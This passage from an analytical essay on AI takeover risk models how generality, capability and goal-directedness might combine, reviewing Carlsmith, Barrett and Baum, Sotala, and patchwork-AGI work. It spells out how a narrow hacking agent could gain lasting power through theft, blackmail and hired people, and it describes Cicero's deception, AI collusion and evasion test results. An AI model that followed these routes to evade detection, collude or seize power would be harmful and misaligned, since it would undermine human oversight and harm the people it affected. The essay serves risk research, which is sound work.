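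Researchers could also compare two systems with the same computing budget on long projects. One would be a predictor trained without rewards for consequences, inside a scaffold that held the target. The other would be a model trained with rewards for finishing projects. If the predictor came close, frontier capability wouldn't require a model with its own goals, and leaving them out would cost developers little. If the predictor fell far behind, Branwen's argument would apply to Scientist AI. LawZero hasn't published such a comparison, and it couldn't run a fair one until it had a predictor of similar size.

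Spillover requires a different kind of evidence. MacDiarmid and colleagues knew which tasks allowed cheating, so they knew where to apply their remedy. A company training a model on thousands of tasks usually won't know this. To show that narrow training can have narrow effects, researchers would have to train a model without knowing the flaws in its training. People who hadn't designed the training would then have to test the model broadly, in conversation and in long agentic work.

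## Thresholds, products and substitutes: how the properties might combine into risk

Experiments might show that capability and goal-directedness can be only partly separated. A predictor trained like Scientist AI could turn out to be general and superhuman but still slightly favour some outcomes over others. Whether that is dangerous depends on how the three properties combine. If takeover requires a substantial amount of each, the slight preference is harmless, but if great capability can make up for weak goals, it may be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that agency is a matter of degree but give no formula for combining their pillars. Aguirre's tiers count how many properties are strong, which implies a cut-off for each.

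### Three rules and a worked example

Suppose researchers could score each property from 0 to 1, with *G* for generality, *C* for capability and *A* for goal-directedness (*A* for aims).

Under a threshold rule, a system is dangerous only if all three scores reach a cut-off *k*:

dangerous only if *G* ≥ *k*, *C* ≥ *k* and *A* ≥ *k*

A candle works roughly this way. It goes out when there is too little oxygen in the air, however much wax is left.

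Under a product rule, the risk shrinks in proportion to each property but has no cut-off:

risk is proportional to *G* × *C* × *A*

Under a substitution rule, strength in one property makes up for weakness in another. In the simplest version, full substitution, the risk depends only on the average:

risk is proportional to (*G* + *C* + *A*) / 3

Suppose a general, highly capable adviser with very weak goals scores 0.9 for generality, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for goal-directedness, while an agent scores 0.9 on all three. With a cut-off of 0.5 for each property, the adviser is safe and the agent is dangerous. Under the product rule, the adviser scores 0.081 and the agent 0.729, so the adviser carries a ninth of the risk. Under full substitution, the adviser averages 0.63 and the agent 0.9, so the adviser's weaker goals remove less than a third of the risk.

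The scores are invented, since nobody has a scale on which goal-directedness measures 0.1. In this example, reducing a property to a low level protects people completely only under a threshold rule. Under the product rule, the property has to be exactly zero. Under full substitution, even zero leaves some risk, because an adviser with no goals would still average 0.6.

The product rule also suits a regulator who is sure that thresholds exist but doesn't know where they are. Suppose each property has its own threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and independent of the other two. A system's chance of passing the generality threshold is then *G*, and its chance of passing all three is *G* × *C* × *A*. The adviser would therefore have an 8.1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

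### Degrees of substitution

Full substitution is an extreme case. Economists describe the cases in between with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution, which they use for questions such as how easily machines can replace workers. With equal weights on the three properties, it is

risk score = [(*G*ʳ + *C*ʳ + *A*ʳ) / 3]¹ᐟʳ

The parameter *r*, which can be any number up to 1, sets how easily one property can replace another. The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − *r*), so a higher *r* means easier replacement. The table gives scores for the adviser and for a version of it with no goals. The agent scores 0.9 in every row.

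| *r* | Elasticity | Adviser (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | No goals (0.9, 0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Approaching minus infinity | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The top row is the plain average. As *r* approaches 0, the formula becomes the cube root of the product, so it ranks systems in the same order as the product rule. In the bottom row, the score equals the weakest of the three properties, and a threshold rule is met when that property reaches the cut-off.

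So the three rules are closely related. If *r* is zero or negative, a system that completely lacks one property poses no risk, but if *r* is positive, the other two properties can produce some risk by themselves.

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so two researchers who score the properties on different scales could agree on how dangerous every system is but disagree about whether the properties multiply or add. However, changing the scale can't create or remove a threshold, a level of one property below which the other two stop mattering. Anyone who proposes to remove a property needs to know whether such a threshold exists.

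### Many copies

Software is cheap to copy, so the number of copies matters as well as the scores of each one. Let *p* be the chance that a single copy succeeds at something disastrous. If *N* copies each have that chance independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.0001, this is about 10 per cent for 1,000 copies, about 63 per cent for 10,000 and more than 99.9 per cent for 100,000.

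Under the product rule, extra copies can make up for a low score on one property. Suppose the agent that scores 0.9 throughout has a *p* of 0.0001. The adviser has a ninth of that risk, so 10,000 copies of it would have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one success. With 90,000 copies, the chance would rise to about 63 per cent, the same as for 10,000 copies of the agent. Under a threshold rule, the adviser's *p* is zero and no number of copies changes that. A regulator who relied on the product rule would therefore have to limit the number of copies as well as the properties of each one.

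However, copies of the same model aren't independent, because they have the same weights and so tend to produce similar plans and make similar mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world's defences contain a hole the model can exploit. If the hole exists, each copy has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through it, and otherwise every copy fails. A copy picked at random still has a 0.0001 chance of success. But the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies succeeds is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the copies were independent. It is lower because all the copies fail whenever the hole doesn't exist, which is 999 times out of 1,000.

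Defenders can strengthen this effect by studying one failed attempt and blocking the same method everywhere. Variety among models weakens it, because different models have different weaknesses, so more of their attempts would be independent chances to succeed. However, Drexler suggested training AI services differently to make it harder for them to collude. Which consideration matters more depends on whether people are more worried about AIs cooperating or about a single lucky attempt.

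The formula can also underestimate the danger, because it assumes that the copies work alone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages, and a group that divides up the work may succeed at something that none of its members could do in any number of separate attempts. The formula also treats *N* as fixed, which would be wrong for replicators whose numbers grow.

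### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced a numerical estimate of takeover risk that starts from three properties. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with:

- advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy
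- agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world
- strategic awareness, meaning that their model of the world is good enough to predict what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve

Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" uses the term "APS systems" for AI systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its words to promote an objective.

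Carlsmith's list has agentic planning where the three-property claim has goal-directedness, but it doesn't include generality. A system could have advanced capability in only a few fields, though it would need fairly broad knowledge to have strategic awareness. He also allows an APS system to consist of many parts that don't plan individually, so his argument applies to combinations of parts as well as single models.

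He then estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
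| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He had already called the numbers unstable, because plausible low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

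Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of events, not the amounts of properties that a system has, so he isn't using the product rule. The properties enter through the definition of an APS system, which treats each as present or absent, as a threshold rule does. But he doesn't think the real boundary is sharp. He writes that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and that he has never heard of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger and doubts that one exists.

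Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the premises to be independent, because each probability is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about its own calculation, and adds that an analyst must also count disasters outside the modelled sequence, such as gradual disempowerment, unless there is a reason to put their probability at zero.

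Carlsmith made an allowance of this kind for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. He would add "maybe a percentage point or two" to his 5 per cent, partly because systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too. The exceptions would then make up between a sixth and nearly a third of the total. Some of them have nothing to do with a missing property, such as developers deploying a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He also describes the adjustment as especially unprincipled. Still, it is a rare attempt to put a number on how far a claim like the three-property claim might fail.

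Carlsmith's second premise also bears on Drexler's hope. He gives a 20 per cent chance that incentives turn out weak, mainly because collections of specialised systems, or networks that don't plan, might be able to do the valuable work. He would be much less worried if they could, but he thinks strong incentives are four times as likely.

Adding premises to an estimate like this tends to bias the total downward, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also gives about 5 per cent. He admits this is only a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

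### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Engineers often represent the causes of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to the events that could lead to it. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far beyond people in every respect. Six conditions near the top must all hold:

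- self-improvement can lead to superintelligence
- someone builds the AI that begins the process
- attempts to contain it fail
- people fail to give it safe goals
- it doesn't make its own goals safe
- nobody can deter it from acting on unsafe ones

An AND gate is a threshold rule in which every score is either 0 or 1. If any of the six conditions fails, there is no catastrophe of this kind. The three-property claim has the same structure.

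Lower down, the tree contains OR gates. The AI that begins the process could be a general one, a copy of a human brain in software, or a "self-improvement specialist" that is worse than people at most things but very good at coding and AI research. Such a specialist would score low on generality in its developers' tests, yet it could turn itself into a system that scored highly on everything. A threshold rule could therefore be correct at every moment and still mislead a regulator who measured the system only once. The test should also cover properties a system could acquire, as Aguirre's rules do for autonomy that customers can easily add.

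Barrett and Baum were unsure about some of the gates and labelled two of them "AND/OR?". One concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in, such as giving the AI safe goals, keeping its goals stable or leaving it open to correction. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the precautions fail only when all four measures fail, which makes this an AND gate. It is an OR gate if all four are necessary, because a single failure then makes the goals unsafe. If each measure independently had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that the precautions fail would be about 6 per cent with an AND gate and about 94 per cent with an OR gate.

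They suggest coding both gates and perhaps giving each a probability, and the rules for combining properties could be treated the same way. A reader who is 80 per cent sure of the threshold rule and gives the other 20 per cent to the product rule should assign the adviser a fifth of the risk it has under the product rule, not the zero it has under the threshold rule. A low score therefore rules out the risk only if the reader is certain of the threshold rule. The fault tree can't justify that certainty, because Barrett and Baum gave its parts no probabilities.

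### Sotala's many routes

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, warns against concentrating on the story in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics rightly say that such a specific story is unlikely, but there are many others, any of which could end in disaster. If there were five independent routes to disaster with a 2 per cent chance each, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent, and closing one route would lower it only to 7.8 per cent. The actual routes aren't independent, because an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might also find a way to make itself far more powerful (Sotala 2016, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*).

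This is consistent with the claim that every route requires generality, capability and goal-directedness, because each route could still require several conditions.

Sotala's strongest challenge to that is the idea of crucial capabilities. An AI that was good enough at social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare might do enormous damage without being superhuman at anything else. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter that the 2018 post summarises, Sotala expects that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the world's defences, as it does for Drexler, and on what the AI controls. Sotala notes that someone authorised to launch a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence. Here affordances make up for capability,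 as a substitution rule would predict.

How much of each property is necessary also depends on the kind of disaster. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for an AI to achieve complete world domination. Sotala's weaker concept, a major strategic advantage, is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. A takeover normally requires a decisive advantage, because people must be unable to take power back, and an AI could kill millions without achieving that. Even if the threshold rule holds for both kinds of disaster, the thresholds for a catastrophe may be much lower than those for a takeover, so a system could be too limited to take over and still be extremely dangerous.

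The distinction also affects when an AI might act. An AI that expects a decisive advantage later has reason to wait for it. But if a rival AI might move first, waiting could lower its chances, so it may act even with little chance of success. Sotala describes a scenario in which many AIs of modest ability reason this way, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This resembles the many-copies formula with a small *p* and a large *N*, except that *p* could rise, because each attack might leave governments and other institutions less able to cope with the next. Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

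In another of Sotala's scenarios, a company officially uses an AI only as an adviser. The advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, and the AI is effectively in control. Here employees' trust makes up for the AI's lack of affordances. The AI still has goals, and it nudges the company toward acquiring more power and sabotages competing AI projects.

Three of Sotala's four example scenarios involve AIs that work against people. In the fourth, companies and governments hand over decisions to narrow systems that gradually become general through upgrades. That might count as a loss of control but not a takeover. So the scenarios give good reasons to doubt that a takeover requires great generality or superhuman ability in every field, but much weaker reasons to think that AIs without goals could take over.

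### A scale that adds and multiplies

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't combine their four dimensions of agents into one measure of risk, but they do use a combining rule within one of them. Efficacy, which is close to affordances, depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on how much that environment matters. They grade it from 0 to 5:

| Impact of the agent | Simulated environment | Acts through people | Physical environment |
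|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents by how much influence they have and what kind of environment they act in, and they present the grades as a rough guide that needs refinement. An agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment, as it would if the two factors were multiplied. For all other agents, the factors substitute for each other one for one. An agent with slight influence over physical objects gets a 3, and so does one with complete control of a simulation. A scale can therefore allow generous substitution and still give complete protection when influence is exactly zero.

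Their profiles of real systems show how the rule for combining grades can change a ranking. They grade a Waymo self-driving car at 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. The car ranks higher if the grades are multiplied (128 to 108) or added (14 to 13). Claude ranks higher if each system is judged by its lowest grade, which is 3 for Claude and 2 for the car.

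The calculation is only suggestive, because the grades are ordered labels and the gap between 2 and 3 may not equal the gap between 3 and 4. But most people would find the last ranking more sensible for takeover risk, since a car that can only drive is unlikely to take over. This gives some support for treating generality as a requirement rather than one contribution among several. For other harms, such as road deaths, the car should rank first, so there may be no single rule that works for every kind of harm.

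### What data could tell the rules apart

More incidents among more advanced systems wouldn't show which rule is correct, because risk increases under every rule if developers raise all three properties together. The informative systems are those high in two properties and low in the third.

The rules make different predictions about such systems. Suppose generality stays at 0.9 and researchers double capability from 0.45 to 0.9:

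| Goal-directedness | Threshold at 0.5 | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stays safe | 0.041 to 0.081 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| 0.9 | Becomes dangerous | 0.36 to 0.73 | 0.75 to 0.90 |

Under the threshold rule, extra capability does not increase the risk while goals are weak. Under the product rule, it doubles the risk however strong the goals are, so the absolute increase is nine times as large with strong goals as with weak ones. Under full substitution, it adds 0.15 to the risk whether goals are weak or strong.

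Researchers could run a version of this experiment in simulated workplaces, measuring something less drastic than takeover, such as attempts to disable monitoring. They would train models of several sizes, with and without rewards for results, and test every combination. Anthropic's experiment on cheating, which varied the training instructions, covers a small part of this grid, but it doesn't show whether the same remedy would work on a much more capable model. A full grid would also require a general, very capable system without goals, such as a finished Scientist AI.

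Existing data are poorly suited to estimating how the properties combine into risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which model structures, such as fault trees, suit which AI risks. It reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, although this is rarely justified. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45.

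Incident records usually show that something happened but not which tools or abilities the AI system used, so nobody could score the system on the three properties. Benchmarks show whether a system has a capability, but not how often the system would use that capability harmfully. Experts can estimate the missing numbers, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle without data to calibrate their judgement. A more basic gap, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), is that few accounts explain step by step how present AI systems could become a catastrophic threat. Without such an account, it is hard to say which property each step requires.

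Researchers would struggle to confirm a threshold even with a good experiment, because they would have to show that the risk below it is zero, not just small. If they see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 10,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.0003. If a company then ran 10,000 independent copies, each with that chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 95 per cent.

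## Narrow superhuman agents in linked domains

Generality looks like the easiest of the three properties to leave out, because engineers have built superhuman goal-directed systems without it, such as chess engines, for decades. Chess engines pose little threat because winning at chess gives them no advantage outside chess. But hacking, trading, persuasion and military planning are coupled domains, meaning that an advantage in one spreads to others. For example, an agent that could break into any bank could steal money without being good at banking.

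Bengio and colleagues think narrow systems are unlikely to escape human control, because they lack the general knowledge needed to do so. Their examples are systems that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer in medical images. They offer "strong assurances" only if developers choose a domain that gives the system no expertise in areas that would help it escape, such as persuasion and hacking. These assurances therefore don't cover a narrow AI that specialises in hacking.

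### From one advantage to lasting power

Suppose a company trains an agent only to break into computer networks and keep its access, and rewards it for the number of machines it controls. The agent knows nothing about law, politics or biology, but no human defender can keep it out. It might gain lasting power like this:

1. It breaks into networks that their owners thought were secure.
2. It turns access into money and secrets. Bengio and colleagues mention hacking into cryptocurrency wallets and collecting material for blackmail.
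3. It pays or blackmails people to do what it can't do, such as renting data centres, signing contracts and repairing machines.
4. It uses those people to protect its access, for example by getting officials to drop an investigation.
5. Eventually it controls so many essential systems that nobody can remove it without doing unacceptable damage.

The agent's domain covers breaking in and stealing but not hiring people. Someone who knows no law can still hire a lawyer, but they have to realise they need one and notice if the lawyer cheats them. An agent with no idea what an investigation is won't pay anyone to stop one. So the agent needs some general competence. It may need much less than a skilled person has, because prices, reviews and contracts help customers buy things they don't understand.

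The agent could also gain generality by paying for advice from a general chatbot that has no goals of its own. Together they would have all three properties, though neither AI would have all three alone. A takeover by this arrangement would be consistent with the three-property claim only if the claim applies to whole arrangements rather than single AIs.

How long the power would last depends on the domain.

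| Domain | What a superhuman advantage brings | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Control of machines, money, secrets | Find the intruder and rebuild the machines |
| Trading | Money | Freeze the accounts or stop the trading |
| Persuasion | Votes, donations, help from officials | Cut off contact |
| Military planning | Victories for whoever follows the plans | Stop following the plans |

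Money is probably the easiest of these to take back, because it works only while banks and courts recognise the owner's claim. It also accumulates slowly. A fund that started with $1 billion and earned 30 per cent a year would need about 20 years to reach $190 billion, and its own trades would probably move prices against it long before then.

Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strictly hierarchical government or company, a persuasive AI could influence just the leaders and let them direct everyone else. But each attempt risks exposing the plan. If every official the AI approached had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none did would be about 36 per cent after 20 approaches and 8 per cent after 50. The AI could improve its odds by building trust for months before asking for anything.

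An AI military planner has no power unless commanders act on its plans. But if their side would lose a war without it, they may feel unable to stop using it, like the employees in Sotala's scenario who wouldn't contradict an adviser that had never been wrong.

Hacking is the most worrying of the four because stolen access doesn't depend on anyone's consent. A network's owners have to find the intruder before they can remove it.

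### Would a narrow agent anticipate being switched off?

The main objection to all of these scenarios is that a narrow system has no model of people noticing what it is doing and shutting it off. This is convincing for many systems. For example, a trading agent that learned only from prices has no concept of a regulator, so it has no reason to hide from one. Its unusual profits would attract attention, and someone would shut it off.

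An agent might learn to avoid trouble without understanding it. If exchanges had often suspended its trading after certain patterns of orders, it would stop using those patterns because the suspensions cost it money. But this kind of learning takes many repetitions, and a permanent shutdown happens only once, so the agent couldn't learn to avoid one this way unless its developers simulated shutdowns during training.

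The objection is weaker in domains where opponents notice and react. For example, a general has to guess what the enemy suspects, and a burglar has to think about alarms.

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, is a narrow agent built for such a domain. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they can break their promises. Cicero's planning module predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chose moves in response. A language model trained on conversations from more than 40,000 online games then wrote messages to fit those moves. In 40 games against people in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one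 game.

Cicero's developers tried to keep it honest by tying its messages to the moves it was planning at the time, but it could change its plans afterwards. Peter Park and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* (2024) that some of its deception was premeditated. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they could attack. In another game, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

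So a narrow agent that knows very little about the world can still model what people believe and use that to deceive them. But Cicero predicted only the other players, and its planning didn't represent the people outside the game who could switch it off. The girlfriend excuse did concern something outside the game, but it is the kind of thing human players write to each other, and there is no sign that Cicero was protecting itself. Its power also ended when each game did. It may not have been very persuasive, since *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) found that it beat people mainly through strategy.

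Hacking comes closer to answering the objection. Defenders who find and delete an intruder's program do much the same thing as operators who shut down their own agent. The agent also runs on a computer, so the skills it uses against other people's machines would work on its operators' machines too.

How well current AI breaks into networks is a separate question from how well it avoids detection. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the hardest simulated network AISI has used to test AI models. Unlike an earlier network, it had no deliberately planted way in. The models had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the part of the network used for research. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs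 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours.

These results show that the models are very good at breaking in, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could stay hidden. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff, human or AI, to notice and respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let them start from a better position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioning that the results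 aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* did measure evasion. The model averaged 100 per cent on short exercises in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but 52 per cent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. On these tests, at least, the ability to break in has improved faster than the ability to go unnoticed, and a hacking agent would need both for a lasting takeover.

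### Pricing algorithms that learned not to compete

A narrow agent that couldn't take over alone might have a better chance with partners. Bengio and colleagues, who argue for narrow AI, make an exception for this case. They reason that if two AIs can reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, cooperating is rational even if nobody programmed them to do it.

The best-known experimental evidence comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple pricing algorithms compete repeatedly in a simulated market. Each algorithm used Q-learning, which estimates how much profit each action will eventually bring in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. The algorithms aimed only for profit and couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive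 price.

The algorithms kept prices high by punishing undercutting. When one cut its price, the others temporarily cut theirs, then gradually returned to high prices. Suppose, for example, that two shops each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price. A shop that undercuts the other earns 15 in the first week, but the resulting price war reduces its earnings to 5 in the second, followed by 7 and 9 as prices recover. It earns 36 over the four weeks, instead of the 40 it would have earned by keeping its price high. An algorithm that tries both strategies often enough learns not to undercut.

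Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied costs, demand and the number of firms, and when they added uncertainty. These algorithms had no concept of a rival, a customer or an agreement, so collusion against customers doesn't require generality.

The experiment is much more limited evidence about takeover. The algorithms could only set prices, and a shopkeeper could have switched any of them off. Their punishments deterred other algorithms but wouldn't have deterred a person. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues said the economic risk from algorithmic collusion was real but its seriousness was still difficult to assess.

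Bengio and colleagues are concerned about collusion between narrow agents with complementary skills, which is harder to achieve than collusion between pricing algorithms. Those algorithms all did the same job and could learn from a very large number of rounds. A hacking agent could steal a company's unpublished results and a trading agent could profit from them, but the hacker would first have to discover that the trader valued them and then get something in return. Neither could easily check whether the other had kept the bargain.

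Advanced AIs might cooperate more easily than people, because they can communicate quickly and might be able to inspect each other's workings. Bengio and colleagues think copies of the same AI are especially likely to collude, since they would share goals. But copies of a narrow agent would also lack the same skills, so a group made up only of copies of a hacking agent would not understand contracts.

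### Patchwork AGI

Some agents are built to work with others, so they don't need to discover the benefits of cooperation. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall well short of general intelligence but have complementary skills. They cite Drexler's services model as a precedent and focus on the case in which nobody plans the result.

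One example is a group of agents that can do financial analysis, although none of its members can. One agent takes a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into the report.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because specialists are often cheaper than the most capable model, and a company has little reason to pay for that model if a smaller one does the job well enough. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to appear. If it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster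 than safeguards are developed.

The change might also be sudden. Adding a better coordinating agent could make a seemingly harmless network much more capable, even if none of the other agents changed. Testing agents one at a time would miss this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems in a wide range of subjects that none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

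A patchwork could also include people. An agent network might hire a technician to repair a machine or an expert to answer a narrow question, while deciding for itself what to pursue. The hacking agent also needed to hire people, but a network of many different agents would be much better able to choose and supervise them.

The hypothesis explains where the missing generality could come from, but takeover also requires something to keep the whole network directed toward power. In the financial example, the aim comes from the client and ends when the report is finished. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups of agents, like corporations, may have motivations distinct from those of their members. This is possible, but more speculative than the claim about skills. A lasting aim is more likely to come from a coordinating agent that has one, or from a person who gives it one.

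They say their framework is about a future large-scale network, not today's agents. Part of their case was soon out of date. In December 2025, they wrote that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 a month later was well above that. As single models become more general, developers have less need to assemble general ability from parts, although the argument from cost still applies.

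Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and having people check outputs before they affect the outside world. These measures would weaken the links between domains that make a narrow advantage dangerous. They would also make the markets much less useful, as the approval step would for Aguirre's composite systems.

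### Whether anyone is building strong narrow agents

All of this matters less if developers aren't building narrow agents with dangerous skills, and in 2026 the leading results in hacking and persuasion came from general models.

The two Astra models that solved AISI's network are general-purpose language models. So is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

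Products sold as specialists may still be general. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that is more willing to help with cybersecurity.

Persuasion shows a similar pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI persuaders were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

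In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

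This suggests that a narrow persuader would be at a disadvantage, because the person it is talking to can raise subjects it knows nothing about. It could still work on a single topic, such as one charity. The results also suggest that persuasion alone would be a weak route to lasting power. When the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that relied on changing people's minds would need them to keep talking with it. However, the experiments involved strangers and members of the public, so they don't show how well an AI could influence one important official over many months.

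Bengio and colleagues explain why the strongest systems tend to be general. Training on many tasks improves performance on each, because a model can reason by analogy from one subject to another. If this holds for hacking and persuasion, a developer who insisted on a narrow system would get a weaker one, and competitors would have little reason to follow. The 2026 results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because nobody has published a comparison between a general model and a system trained with similar resources on hacking alone.

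A takeover by a single narrow agent looks unlikely because the agent would need some competence outside its domain, and because the developers with the most resources are building more general systems. The second reason is not reassuring, since a superhuman hacker that also understands law, money and people has none of the gaps that make a takeover hard for a narrow hacker to complete.

Strong narrow agents could still appear later as by-products of general ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a safe general AI could generate training data for a narrow one, which might be superhuman in its field. They intend this as a safety measure and would leave hacking and persuasion out of the data. Another developer could use the same method to make a small, cheap agent that specialised in hacking.

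## Many narrow systems optimising proxies, with no general agent

Most narrow systems have no opponent to deceive or defeat. They rank videos, price insurance or choose which tax returns an inspector should read, and each one raises a number that somebody picked. The number is usually a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. A company that runs a video site would like its users to be glad they visited, but it can count only clicks and minutes watched.

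No single narrow system could take over a country. Several writers argue that a society could still lose control of its future by handing decisions to many AI systems, even if none of them sought power. These writers give different reasons and assume different amounts of generality in the systems.

### Getting what people can measure

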